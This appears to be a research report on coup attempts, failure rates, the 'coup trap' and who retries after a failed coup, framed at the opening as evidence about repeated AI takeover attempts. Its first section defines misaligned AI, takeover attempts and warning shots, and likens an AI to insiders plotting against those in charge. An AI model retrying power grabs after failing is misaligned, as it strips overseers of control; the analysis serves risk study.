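# Repeated coup attempts and what they show about repeated attempts by AI to seize power

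## What counts as a coup attempt, a failure and a retry

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders of a state to remove the person who governs it. Political scientists have recorded close to 500 attempts since 1950, and about half failed. In some countries no further attempt followed a failure, while in others somebody tried again within days or weeks and occasionally succeeded. Research on coups is therefore relevant to the more general question of what happens after a bid for power fails.

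The same question comes up about artificial intelligence, where nobody has any cases to count. Coups are one of the few kinds of power grab that are both numerous and well documented, and they resemble what people worry about with AI. A small group inside an organisation, with access to its tools, moves in secret against those in charge and often loses. Plotters and AI systems also differ in ways that may make the comparison misleading, but judging that requires first understanding the coup record on its own terms.

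A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. A takeover attempt is an action by which an AI tries to gain power that humans could not take back. A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to a larger danger.

### Attempts, plots and failed coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive. Nearly every word of this definition excludes some cases. Most later work on coups uses it or a similar one.

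A coup attempt must target the chief executive, here called the ruler. When Argentine officers forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign in 1959, Frondizi stayed in office, so the episode does not count. The people making the attempt must belong to the state, though not necessarily to the army. Powell and Thyne include civilians because members of the government often start a coup alone and the military decides later whether to back it, so a list of purely military coups would omit many of the failures. One such failure was the 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, who could not win over enough of the armed forces. The definition excludes foreign invasions, popular uprisings, rebellions from outside the state and "self-coups", in which a ruler seizes extra powers. An event can qualify without any deaths, and most coups are bloodless.

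The word "overt" separates an attempt from a plot, which is a plan that the authorities uncover or the plotters abandon before anyone makes a visible move. For example, the Haitian government's arrest of eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged coup plan involved a plot, because nobody had yet tried to take power.

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the conspirators seize power and hold it for at least seven days, and as failed otherwise. They took this threshold from work in the 1970s and admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. The main alternative they considered was whether the conspirators installed a government of their own choosing, but this assumes that conspirators want to govern. The officers who overthrew Mauritania's president in 2005, for example, organised elections and barred soldiers from standing in them. Researchers can at least check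 whether conspirators held power for a week. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* requires a month in power, while the data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, a study of autocracies, sets no minimum and counts an attempt as successful if the ruler lost power during the event.

That appendix also distinguishes regime-change coups, which bring down the whole ruling group, from reshuffling coups, which replace only the leader. Of 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006, 38 were regime-change coups and 40 were reshuffling coups. When a coup fails, researchers have to guess which kind it would have been from clues such as the plotters' rank, their ethnic group and any family tie to the ruler. In April 1970, Colonel Octave Cayard took three Haitian coast guard ships and shelled the presidential palace. The appendix classes this as an attempt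 at regime change, a guess that seems reasonable and rests largely on Cayard having come from a service that the Duvalier regime had shut out of power.

### How many attempts, and how many failed

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists of coups into 1,259 alleged events, checked them, and rejected about 810. Of those rejected, 171 had no evidence that anything had happened, 167 involved no open challenge to the ruler and were mostly plots and rumours, and 153 were fighting by insurgents. The remaining events and a handful of new cases gave a total of 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

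Two other datasets matter for the study of failure. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced Colpus, which covers the period since the Second World War and records who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and their relationship to the regime. The largest list is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois. Its current version contains 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Excluding the conspiracies raises the success rate in the Cline Center's data from 41% to 54%.

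The datasets agree much better on successes than on failures, as one would expect, since a change of president is easy to observe. In one study's sample, the correlation between Powell and Thyne's failed coups and those in Colpus is about 0.70, which means one list accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Even that figure may overstate how well independent lists would agree, because compilers consult each other's lists. Powell and Thyne drew on an earlier list from the Center for Systemic Peace, and in 2011 the Center checked its own list against theirs and added cases. Of the 67 events the Cline Center added in a recent update, it found 47 by going through Colpus. An event's presence on two lists is therefore not necessarily independent confirmation of it.

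Sources can also give different dates for the same coup. Ghana had a failed coup on 15 May 1979 and a successful one shortly afterwards. *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha, 2019) dates the successful coup to 5 July, while a list of deposed leaders in *Coups in Africa*, a data feature by the American broadcaster Voice of America, gives 4 June. The gap between the failure and the retry is therefore either about seven weeks or less than three.

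Zhu's working paper *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (2024) has the latest full count of Powell and Thyne's data found for this report. The public file, as loaded in May 2024, listed 491 attempts, 245 of them successful (49.9%). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) still gives "more than 490". The total is now a little higher. *Africa coups*, a news agency summary in Modern Ghana, reports successful coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025 and an attempt in Benin that December. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and warned that substantial revisions to the whole dataset would follow within weeks.

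Coups have become much rarer. The fifteen years with the most attempts all fall between 1958 and 1991, with 1966 at the top (18 attempts). Between 1950 and 2010 the world averaged about seven and a half attempts a year; the difference between the 2011 and 2024 totals suggests two or three a year since then. Africa has had more attempts than any other region, and VOA breaks Powell and Thyne's African figures down by decade:

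| Africa | Coup attempts | Successful | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1959 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 1960–1969 | 41 | 25 | 61% |
| 1970–1979 | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 1980–1989 | 39 | 22 | 56% |
| 1990–1999 | 39 | 16 | 41% |
| 2000–2009 | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| 2010–2019 | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| 2020–October 2023 | 14 | 9 | 64% |

Coup attempts have clearly become less frequent, but the data don't establish a trend in their success rate since 2000. The last rows of the table seem to show plotters getting better at it, but Pew Research Center (2017), using the Center for Systemic Peace's worldwide data, found that success rates had fallen over time and that only a quarter of the 24 attempts made so far that decade had succeeded. The two sources differ in region, end date and how long a coup must last to count as a success. Both also cover only a couple of dozen events per decade, so three or four different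 outcomes would change the conclusion.

Averages also hide large differences between countries. Thailand had 12 attempts and 8 successes. Venezuela had 13 attempts, and every one of them failed.

### What the counts leave out

Plots are the most obvious gap. Powell and Thyne exclude them partly because the international press rarely covers them and partly because rulers invent them. An announced plot gives a government an excuse to declare an emergency or arrest a rival. Powell, Smith and Chacha point out that even a real failed coup gives the ruler a pretext to remove opponents who had nothing to do with it, so rulers have a reason to invent one.

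Requiring a visible move filters out most invented coup attempts, but a ruler can stage the move as well. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* therefore flags an attempt as possibly staged when both the ruler is the only source of evidence for it and his opponents accuse him of arranging it to get rid of rivals. This cautious rule probably misses staged attempts in countries where opponents cannot safely accuse the ruler. Coup lists can also contain ordinary errors. Powell, Smith and Chacha argue that a failed coup in Madagascar in July 1992 was listed because of mistaken early reports, and that the people involved were not part of the state.

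The Cline Center keeps conspiracies in its list under a separate label, which lets researchers study them, but it must decide which events fit that label. It recently withdrew a version of its data because it had mislabeled one event as a conspiracy. The event's identifier ends in 26 November 2025 and appears to refer to the coup in Guinea-Bissau, in which the army took power.

Some failures also left no trace in any source. Powell and Thyne tested for this kind of bias by checking whether the events they could not verify clustered in particular regions or periods, and found no significant pattern. The test is useful, but it covers only events that at least one earlier researcher had listed. It would miss, for example, a colonel who sounded out two friends, got a cold answer and dropped the idea.

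The hardest gap to deal with is the attempt that nobody made because it looked hopeless. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, describe the plotter's choice with a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance of success, *B* the value of winning and *L* the loss from failing (prison, exile, death), and let *S* be the value of leaving things as they are. A rational plotter goes ahead only if

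*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*S* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*).

If a plotter places zero value on the status quo and losing is as bad for him as winning is good, he needs a better than 50% chance of winning for an attempt to be worthwhile. If losing is three times as bad, he needs a better than 75% chance.

Zhu assumes that gains and losses are about equal and notes that the resulting threshold of 50% is close to the observed success rate of 49.9%. But if plotters judged their chances correctly and moved only when these were above 50%, the average success rate would also be above 50%, because it would include coups with excellent prospects. A rate of about one half suggests instead that the threshold is lower, that plotters overrate their chances, or that some move because they expect to be arrested anyway. Zhu allows for some of this, including plotters who act to save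 themselves.

Coups were attempted in only about 4% of country-years since 1950, and those attempts were not a random sample. The figure that half of coups succeed covers only those that somebody thought worth trying, so it is a poor guide to the chances of an officer picked at random. When no further attempt follows a failed coup, it may be that nobody wanted to try again, or that several people wanted to but thought their chances were poor.

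### Three meanings of "retry"

A retry is a coup attempt that follows a failed one. It can mean an attempt by the same people, by their faction, or by anyone in the same country. Datasets organised by country and date measure only the last kind unless someone adds the names of those involved. Venezuela had twelve retries by that measure, but the count doesn't show whether one group or a dozen unconnected groups made them. Colpus helps to distinguish these cases, as does a dataset by Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) that sorts coups by the rank of the officers who led them.

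Whether a second coup attempt counts as a retry can depend on who makes it, as Haiti shows. On 2 April 1989, four officers kidnapped the ruler, General Prosper Avril, and drove him to the airport to deport him, but his presidential guard rescued him there. The government deported three of the rebels on 4 April, and another coup failed on 5 April. The second attempt was a retry if an attempt by anyone counts, and it may have been one if the same faction must try again, but three of the original rebels were already out of the country. Colonel Assimi Goïta led coups in Mali in August 2020 and May 2021, but the second was not a retry because the first had succeeded.

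Coups that hold power for only a few days can be hard to classify. Powell and Thyne count a coup as a success if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. The leaders of the Soviet coup of 1991 removed President Gorbachev for three days before the attempt collapsed, so it counts as a failure, and another attempt by the same men would have been a retry. If they had held power for eight days before falling, the coup would have counted as a success and a new attempt would not have been a retry, although the men would have been in much the same position: exposed, out of office and perhaps keen to return. The seven-day rule gives a sensible answer for 1991, but it is less convincing for coups that last about a week, and anyone counting retries should look at those cases one by one.

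The other case is a coup that somebody reverses. If loyal troops restore the ruler within a week, as Avril's guard did within hours, the coup has failed. The rescue is not a coup attempt, because it restores the sitting executive instead of removing him. If rival officers overthrow the new government later, both coups are successes. In Nigeria, a coup removed Prime Minister Abubakar Tafawa Balewa in January 1966, and a counter-coup that July removed General Johnson Aguiyi-Ironsi, who had taken over. These were two successful coups in under seven months, with no failure and therefore no retry in any sense. Such pairs are part of the coup trap, the tendency of countries with past coups to have more of them.

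Congo-Brazzaville falls between the two. On 3 August 1968 the army ousted President Massamba-Débat, then reinstated him a day later. On 5 August a leading officer, Marien Ngouabi, set up a rival ruling council. Fighting broke out at the end of the month, and on 4 September Ngouabi announced that the president had resigned. Powell and Thyne's data list two coups, in early and late August, which makes the second a retry within four weeks. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* merges them into one drawn-out change of regime, which makes them a single continuous attempt.

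## The coup trap: whether one coup causes the next

The coup trap, in which countries with past coups go on to have more, could arise in two ways. A coup might raise the risk of the next one, for instance by showing other officers that a coup can work. Or some countries might be at high risk every year because they are poor or have weak institutions, and so would have repeated coups even if none of them led to another.

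Both explanations could be true. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio, 2025) describes a cycle in which features such as low economic development keep a country's risk of a coup high, and each coup raises it further. The relative size of the two effects matters for judging what an attempt changes. If the after-effect is large, a coup leaves a country less stable than it was the day before, but if lasting differences between countries explain nearly everything, the coup is mostly a sign of how unstable the country already was.

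### Londregan and Poole's finding

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, analysed data from 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Powell and Thyne count this among the early cross-national studies of coups, done when most researchers studied a single region. Londregan and Poole studied what makes a coup overthrow a government, so their results concern successful coups and don't directly show what follows a failed one.

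Poor countries have more coups, but this could be because poverty leads to coups or because coups frighten off investors and keep countries poor. "Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power" (Londregan and Poole, 1990) therefore allowed for influence in both directions. It found that low income strongly raised the risk of a coup, and that a coup raised the risk of further coups. It found little evidence that coups reduced income growth.

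Each doubling of income per head cut the probability of a successful coup by between 40% and 70%, depending on the region, according to the economist Benjamin Friedman in *Thailand, Ghana and the Military "Coup Trap"* (2005), a book excerpt published by The Globalist. He cites a "classic study" that proposed the idea of a coup trap, evidently Londregan and Poole's. At those rates, a country that doubled its income three times would be left with between 3% and 22% of its original risk.

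Friedman's own example shows how loosely this fits individual countries. Thailand and Ghana had almost the same income per head around 1980, but by 2005 Thailand's was $7,500 and Ghana's was $2,200. By his figures, Thailand's coup risk should have been well under half of Ghana's. But Thailand then had successful coups in 2006 and 2014, while Ghana has had none since 1981.

Two countries are weak evidence, but later statistical work also gives reasons to doubt that income has such a large effect. In *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000) found that a recession in the previous year raised the probability of a coup attempt by 47% on average, while the level of income had only a weak effect. Gassebner and colleagues (discussed below) likewise found that coups were reliably linked to slow growth but not to low income. Both studies counted failed attempts as well as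 successes, so income may matter more for whether a coup succeeds than for whether anyone tries.

Friedman describes the trap as a loop in which poverty leads to coups and coups deepen poverty. Londregan and Poole found little evidence that coups deepen poverty, but newer research supports the claim. *Coups Cut GDP 10–12% Within Five Years*, a summary by PoliSciData, reports that successful coups reduce income per head by that amount, with no sign of recovery by the fifth year. Even if this is right, the loop is weak, because by Friedman's figures for how income affects coup risk, a 10–12% loss would raise a yearly risk of 3% to 3.2–3.7%. If one coup makes another much more likely, it must do so mostly through politics and the army.

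Researchers have suggested several ways one coup could cause the next. Plotters have to find each other in secret and trust each other to show up, and Gassebner and colleagues note that a recent coup proves a group of officers managed to do this. In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, Belkin and Schofer (2003) argue that coups make force look like an acceptable way to change governments and weaken the courts and legislatures that might have stopped the next one. They also quote the political scientist Samuel Finer's older observation that officers who have just won often face a threat from rebellious units elsewhere in the army. Nigeria's counter-coup of July 1966 fits that description. Most of these mechanisms work best when the earlier coup succeeded.

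### How coups can cluster without causing each other

A small calculation shows why the pattern alone cannot establish an after-effect. Suppose that 80% of countries have a 1% risk of a coup each year and the other 20% have a 10% risk. These risks never change, whatever happens. The average risk is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

Now take only the countries that have just had a coup. The risky countries are a minority, but they contribute 2.0 of the 2.8 percentage points, so about 71% of coups happen in them. The expected risk next year among countries that have just had a coup is therefore

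0.71 × 10% + 0.29 × 1% ≈ 7.4%.

This is more than two and a half times the average, even though no coup has caused another and no country has become less stable. The difference arises because the countries that just had a coup are mostly ones that were already at high risk.

The same imaginary world also produces a risk that seems to fade with time. As quiet years pass, the risky countries drop out of the group because they have new coups, and the countries that remain are increasingly the safe ones:

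| Quiet years since the last coup | Share of these countries that are risky | Coup risk in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 49% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 27% | 3.4% |

Every country's risk was constant throughout, but someone who looked at the last column would probably conclude that a coup raises the risk of another and that this effect fades over a couple of decades.

The size of the gap depends on how unequal countries are. If 10% of countries have a 20% yearly risk and the rest have 1%, the average is 2.9%, almost the same as before, but the expected risk after a coup is 14%. For *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, students at the London School of Economics studied 150 countries between 1980 and 2024 and found that a coup in the past five years was associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. They suggest that past coups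 normalise military intervention and make it easier for later plotters to coordinate. Their model accounts for other features of each country, so the comparison with the imaginary world is not exact, but if it doesn't fully capture the lasting differences between countries, those differences alone can easily produce a gap of that size.

### Measuring the lasting differences

Belkin and Schofer tried the most direct way to deal with lasting differences, which is to measure them and hold them constant. They separate the structural risk of a coup, which comes from slow-changing features of a state and its society, from triggers such as an economic crisis or an officer's grievance. They compare structural risk to high cholesterol and triggers to the jog that brings on a heart attack.

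They also explain why past coups are an unreliable measure of risk. When they wrote, neither Syria nor France had had a successful coup for more than thirty years, yet no specialist would have called them equally safe. Syria's rulers had controlled the army through patronage, ethnic favouritism in appointments and rival security forces, and the risk of a coup would probably have returned if they had stopped. A long period without a coup can therefore mean either that a country is at low risk or that its ruler is good at preventing coups.

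Belkin and Schofer built an index of structural coup risk from the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime, and whether the country had had a successful coup in the past ten years. They measured civil society by memberships in international non-governmental organisations, and legitimacy by how open and settled political competition was. Across 167 states between 1960 and 2000, the quarter of country-years with the lowest risk scores had 7 successful or failed coups, about one per 195 country-years. The quarter with the highest scores had 198, about one per seven country-years.

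Those numbers show that coups are very unevenly distributed, but not why, because the index includes past coups and so already reflects any coup trap. Belkin and Schofer's results for first coups are more useful here, because they cover countries with no coup or attempt since 1945, where a recent coup could not have been the cause. Their full model, which adds factors such as wealth, domestic unrest and military rule to the index, still flagged 77% of first coups and attempts. The test was generous, since they had fitted the model to the same data, and 83% of its first-coup warnings were false alarms. Even so, many of these countries were visibly at risk before their first attempt, which is good evidence that lasting differences between countries are real and large.

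They also re-estimated Londregan and Poole's model on their newer data, counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. Each coup in the previous ten years multiplied the odds of another by about 1.8. When they added their structural index, the figure fell to about 1.4. When they also added more controls, the number of recent coups was no longer statistically significant. A doubling of income was associated with about 25% lower odds of a coup before they added the index and 15% lower odds afterwards.

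Part of the apparent after-effect was surely a lasting difference between countries, but this result doesn't show that most of it was. The index includes a marker for a recent successful coup, so some of the after-effect may have been counted under the index instead. Any study that uses controls also has the opposite problem, because researchers can only hold constant what they can measure, and whatever they miss will look like an effect of past coups. Belkin and Schofer, for example, left out officers' grievances because nobody has data on them for every country.

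### Comparing each country with itself

A researcher can instead give each country its own baseline, known as a country effect, and check whether its risk is higher after a coup than at other times in its history. This accounts for anything about the country that never changes, even if nobody has measured it. In the imaginary world above, the comparison would ideally show no after-effect, because a risky country has a 10% risk both before and after a coup.

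Gassebner and colleagues ran this comparison as part of a much larger study. Researchers had proposed about a hundred causes of coups, but whether a cause seemed to matter often depended on the model. The team therefore used extreme bounds analysis, which involves estimating a huge number of models, in this case over three million, and checking which results hold up in nearly all of them. Their models covered 164 countries, month by month, from 1952 to 2011, and counted all coup attempts, successful or not. Every model included seven standard predictors, among them income, growth, democracy, whether the country had had any previous coup attempt, and the time since the last one. They then added every combination of up to three more from a list of 59. They called a predictor robust if at least 90% of the combined distribution of its estimates lay on one side of zero.

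In comparisons of countries within the same region, a previous coup attempt was one of the most reliable predictors of another. It was statistically significant in 99% of the models. On average, the estimated risk was 1.3 percentage points per month higher immediately after an attempt. This is a large increase, given that attempts happen in only about 0.3% of country-months.

When they compared each country with itself, the result disappeared. The average estimate became slightly negative, and only 68% of the distribution lay on one side of zero. The estimate was still statistically significant in 73% of the models, so it must have been significantly positive in some and significantly negative in others.

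This is weak evidence against an after-effect. As Gassebner and colleagues point out, the variable hardly changes over time. It switches from "no previous coup" to "previous coup" at most once in a country's history, so countries that never had a coup contribute nothing to the comparison. The comparison is also biased, which they do not discuss. The period before the switch always ends with a coup, because the first coup causes the switch. Suppose a country has a constant 10% yearly risk and its first coup comes in its third year. Its "before" period then has one coup in three years and its "after" period about one in ten, so the coup seems to have made the country safer. Other countries will err in the opposite direction, but overall the bias makes the estimated effect of a previous coup too low.

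The time since the last coup is a better test because it keeps changing. With country effects included, the three terms that describe it were no longer robust individually, but they remained jointly significant in most of the models. The median p-value was about 3 in a million, although the average was 0.089 because some models gave much weaker results. So even within a single country, the risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on how long ago the last one was. Mixing countries of different types, which produced all of the fading risk in the table above, cannot explain this.

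A temporary problem could explain it, though. A recession or a deadlocked government may last two or three years and provoke two coups in that time, without the first causing the second. Country effects can't rule this out, because they remove only what stays constant in a country. The worry is realistic, because government crises were among the most robust predictors in the analysis, with or without country effects.

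Coups also cluster more tightly than most datasets can show. Gassebner and colleagues used months instead of years partly because 14% of attempts followed another in the same country and year. They still counted only the first attempt in any month and dropped seven others, including one in Haiti in April 1989 and one in Congo-Brazzaville in August 1968. Their analysis therefore misses some of the fastest retries, where it is easiest to imagine one attempt causing the next.

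### Using failed coups as a comparison group

Economists who study how coups affect growth face a similar difficulty. Meyersson notes that weak institutions, social conflict and economic crises may both invite coups and hold back development, so simply comparing countries with and without coups is misleading. One way he addresses this is by comparing successful coups with failed ones. *Leadership Change and Economic Growth in Politically Unstable Countries* (Jong-A-Pin and Yu, 2014) also uses failed coups as a control group, and adjusts for factors that help coups succeed.

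Comparing countries where a coup succeeded with countries where one failed can help show whether one coup causes the next. In both groups somebody thought a coup was worth trying, so the countries should have similar underlying risks, and the outcome often depends on luck. If a country is more likely to have another coup after a success than after a failure, the success itself probably accounts for some of the difference. The comparison still has to adjust for how weak the ruler was, because a weak ruler is more likely to lose the first coup and his replacement may inherit the same weaknesses.

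But this comparison can only measure the effect of success, so it misses any effect that successful and failed coups share. If every attempt taught other officers something useful, whether or not it worked, risk would rise equally in both groups and the comparison would show no effect. To detect a shared effect, researchers need to compare countries that had coup attempts with countries that had none, which brings back the problem of lasting differences between countries.

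None of these methods settles the matter, but they have different weaknesses, so together they support some conclusions. Lasting differences between countries account for a substantial part of the coup trap. They appear before a country's first coup, and controlling for them shrinks the apparent effect of past coups. A coup probably also raises the risk of another, mainly in the period soon afterward, but nobody has cleanly separated this effect from that of temporary crises. Gassebner and colleagues state explicitly that their results show correlation, not causation. The near-universal consensus that past coups cause future ones, as reported in Belkin and Schofer's survey of the literature, therefore looks overconfident.

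### Falling into the trap and getting out of it in Latin America

The lasting differences that matter may be political. In *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, Lehoucq (2026) argues that the formal and informal rules of political competition decide whether a country falls into the trap. His data cover more than 320 coups in eighteen countries between 1900 and 2014, and slightly under half of them removed the president. In his account, presidents are usually overthrown by a coalition of officers and civilians, so a coup depends partly on whether civilian politicians see any point in waiting for the next election. He and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán had earlier studied political competition and Latin American coups in the paper *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap* (2014).

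This explanation makes lasting differences hard to separate from after-effects. Rules of competition can persist for decades, which makes them a lasting difference, but a coup can also change them. For example, the winners might ban a party, leaving its supporters no way back to power except another coup. The first coup would then have caused the second by changing a lasting feature of the country. A statistical model that compares a country with its own long-run average could easily miss this effect.

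Lehoucq tested his theory with a model that correctly predicted 80% of successful coups, then used case studies to examine the other 20%. Half of the misses came in the early twentieth century, when officers were reviving the coup as a way to replace presidents. The other half arose from severe conflicts between elected branches of government, many of them between left and right. He also examined the false alarms, where the model predicted a president's fall but the president survived. He found what he calls an "atmosphere of crisis" in these cases, a widespread belief that the president would not last long. Plotters took advantage of this belief, and whether they succeeded depended partly on skill and luck.

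An atmosphere of crisis is a plausible source of after-effects. In a country where presidents often fall early, people expect the current one to fall too, and an officer who shares that expectation has less reason to stay loyal. But Lehoucq is less convincing when he argues that both his misses and his false alarms are consistent with his theory. If hits, misses and false alarms all count in its favour, it is hard to say what result would have counted against it. A hit rate also means little without the number of false alarms, because any model can raise its hit rate by issuing more warnings. Belkin and Schofer's full model predicted 67% of coups and attempts, but 78% of its warnings were wrong.

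The most valuable part of Lehoucq's work may be his account of two ways countries escaped the coup trap. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attempts to overthrow them and then negotiated a return to elections that the main groups could accept. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged the security forces, co-opted or exiled their civilian opponents and built long-lived dictatorships. The trap ended when political competition changed so that the losers either could expect another fair chance or had no means left to fight.

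Six countries are a small sample, and studying only successful escapes cannot show how often rulers elsewhere tried the same things and failed. Some escapes were also not permanent, such as Chile's, which ended with the 1973 coup. But these cases show that a "lasting" difference can end. A country's 10% yearly risk can change, so the calculation above is too simple in treating countries as two fixed types.

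### Do coups spread between countries?

If a coup can encourage officers in the same army, it might also encourage officers in neighboring countries. This idea became popular in 2021 and early 2022, when six coups succeeded and three failed within twelve months. The UN Secretary-General spoke of an "epidemic" of coups, and the president of Ghana warned of "contagion" in West Africa.

*The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh 2022) argues that they were wrong. The attempts took place in eight of the countries with the most coup attempts since 1950, and all except Chad and Burma had had another attempt within the previous ten years. Singh says officers in these countries did not need to look abroad to learn that a coup could work or how to carry one out. He had also interviewed West African officers who had plotted or attempted coups. They knew about coups in other countries but said these had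 not affected their decisions, which were based on domestic and especially military concerns.

He also cites Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2016), who estimated nearly 1.2 million statistical models and found no evidence that coups spread, although protests and strikes did. They got the same answer with each of several definitions of which countries are connected. Gassebner and colleagues provide some independent support. They tested 59 additional predictors, including the number of coups in the same region the year before, which did not prove robust.

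Singh's point about the countries' histories is weaker than it looks. A contagious disease also spreads fastest among vulnerable people, so the fact that coups struck unstable countries is compatible with contagion. A rough calculation can test his other claim, that the cluster was a coincidence. Between 2015 and 2020 there were about two successful coups a year. If coups happened independently at that rate, any given year would have a 1.7% chance of containing six or more, and the chance of at least one such year in thirty would be about 40%. A coincidence is also easier to find here because these twelve months drew attention for being unusual and did not match a calendar year. The cluster is therefore weak evidence for contagion.

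Coup risk can also rise in several countries at once without any of them copying another. Singh thinks that international norms against coups have weakened because governments and regional organisations punish coups inconsistently and because more powerful states do not share the norm. He does not expect coups to become as common as they were during the Cold War. But if punishment becomes less likely everywhere, a coup becomes more attractive in both Mali and Sudan, even if officers in each country ignore what happens in the other.

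A coup that ends a democracy may still slightly raise the risk of coups in neighbouring countries indirectly, by reducing the region's share of democracies. Gassebner and colleagues found fewer coups in regions where that share was larger, although this result only just met their standard for robustness. On their estimate, the loss of one democracy in a region of fifty countries would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk in each of the others.

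## Who tries again after a failed coup, and what they have learned

Failed and successful coups could easily have different consequences, because a failed coup leaves the ruler in office and exposes the plotters, rather than putting new people in charge of the state. Yet most research on the coup trap either counts them together or leaves out the failures. No published study appears to isolate how a failed attempt affects the risk of another. The available evidence is a rough count, some well-documented sequences of attempts, and theories about what officers conclude when a coup fails.

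### How often another attempt follows

Several explanations of the coup trap depend on the earlier coup having succeeded. Balaji (2025), in *Path Dependence Through Structural Constraints*, a master's thesis on West Africa, argues that a country's first successful coup shows unhappy soldiers that it can be done. That coup also makes loyalty riskier, because an officer who defends a ruler may lose his job or go to prison if the ruler falls. The new rulers are insecure too. Balaji cites Dahl and Gleditsch's finding that fewer than 70% of coup leaders are still in power a year later.

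A failed coup has none of these effects, so if Balaji is right, fewer attempts should follow failures than successes. Venezuela fits this view poorly, since officers there kept trying even though all 13 attempts since 1950 failed. But they may have been following the older example of officers who carried out successful coups in 1945 and 1948.

Most failed coups appear to have been followed by another attempt in the same country. The *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, which describes a version of their data that runs to 2015, lists 474 attempts in 96 countries. If half of them failed, as in the full dataset, there were about 237 failures. At most 96 of those were a country's most recent attempt, so at least 141, or about 59%, were followed by another attempt there by 2015. If half of the most recent attempts were failures, the share would be about 80%.

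These numbers are high, but they don't show that failing caused anyone to try again. The same calculation gives the same lower limit for successful coups. It counts a later attempt by anyone, even thirty years afterward. Much of the repetition also comes from a few countries. Bolivia (23 attempts), Argentina (20) and Sudan (14) account for 12% of the total. As with the coup trap in general, lasting differences between countries could produce the same pattern.

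Failures also tend to happen at unstable moments. Powell and colleagues list 13 transitions to democracy that came soon after a failed coup, six of which also followed a recent successful coup. The failure came first in Bolivia and Ghana, while in Haiti, Argentina, Portugal and Mali other people tried and failed to remove the government that a successful coup had brought in. A coup removed Mali's ruler on 26 March 1991, and another against his successors failed on 14 July. Any later attempt could have resulted from the July failure, the March success, or whatever made both possible. The 13 cases are also a selected group, because all of them ended in democracy.

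Even the order of events can be wrong in the sources. Powell and colleagues date the successful Argentine coup to 22 March 1971 and the failed one to 8 October. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* says President Levingston lost power on 8 October. He fell in March, so the appendix apparently gives the successful coup the date of the failed one. A researcher who relied on it would not see that the failed coup came after the successful one.

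Researchers would learn more from comparing failed coups with successful ones if they also recorded who made the next attempt. They would have to allow for the ruler's time in office, since a failed coup leaves an established ruler in place and a successful one installs a new ruler.

### Who made the next attempt

In each of these sequences somebody did try again, so they show how retries happen but not how often.

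| Country | Failed attempt | Next attempt | Gap | Who made the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | 2 April 1989 | 5 April 1989 (failed) | 3 days | Other soldiers, possibly the same faction |
| Ghana | 15 May 1979 | 4 June 1979 (succeeded) | 20 days | The same leader, freed by other soldiers |
| Sudan | 21 September 2021 | 25 October 2021 (succeeded) | 34 days | The army command, which had put down the failed attempt |
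| Bolivia | 27 June 1981 | 3 August 1981 (succeeded) | 37 days | Dissident officers; overlap with the earlier group unclear |
| Philippines | 28 August 1987 | 1 December 1989 (failed) | 27 months | The same faction and leader, with new allies |
| Niger | 31 March 2021 | 26 July 2023 (succeeded) | 28 months | The guard that had put down the failed attempt |

Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings of Ghana is the clearest case of the same person trying again. He led a small mutiny on 15 May 1979, failed, and went on trial. On 4 June other soldiers broke him out of custody and overthrew the government, and he became head of state. Powell and colleagues give a conflicting July date, which probably belongs to an earlier coup, since the appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* dates General Acheampong's fall to 5 July 1978.

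Rawlings succeeded in June 1979 because his trial had made him famous among soldiers who had taken no part in the May mutiny, and they carried out most of the coup. He had not come up with a better plan in his cell. He handed power to an elected government that September, then overthrew it on 31 December 1981. The 1981 coup was not a retry, because his previous attempt had succeeded. The CIA's *Haiti*, a declassified assessment, groups the takeovers of 1979 and 1981 with Liberia's 1980 coup as the work of junior officers. It compares conditions in Haiti with those in Ghana and Liberia, and identifies five that made such a coup more likely in Haiti and three that made it less likely.

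In the Philippines, several factions tried to remove President Corazon Aquino, who had taken office in February 1986 after mass protests drove out Ferdinand Marcos. Marcos's supporters made the first attempt on 6 July 1986, when they occupied a Manila hotel and declared his running mate acting president. Soldiers loyal to Marcos seized a television station the following January. A separate group of officers, the Reform the Armed Forces Movement, had helped bring Marcos down and then turned against Aquino. One of its leaders, Colonel Gregorio Honasan, led a much bloodier attempt on 28 August 1987. The government captured him that December, but he escaped from a prison ship a few months later and helped lead another attempt in December 1989.

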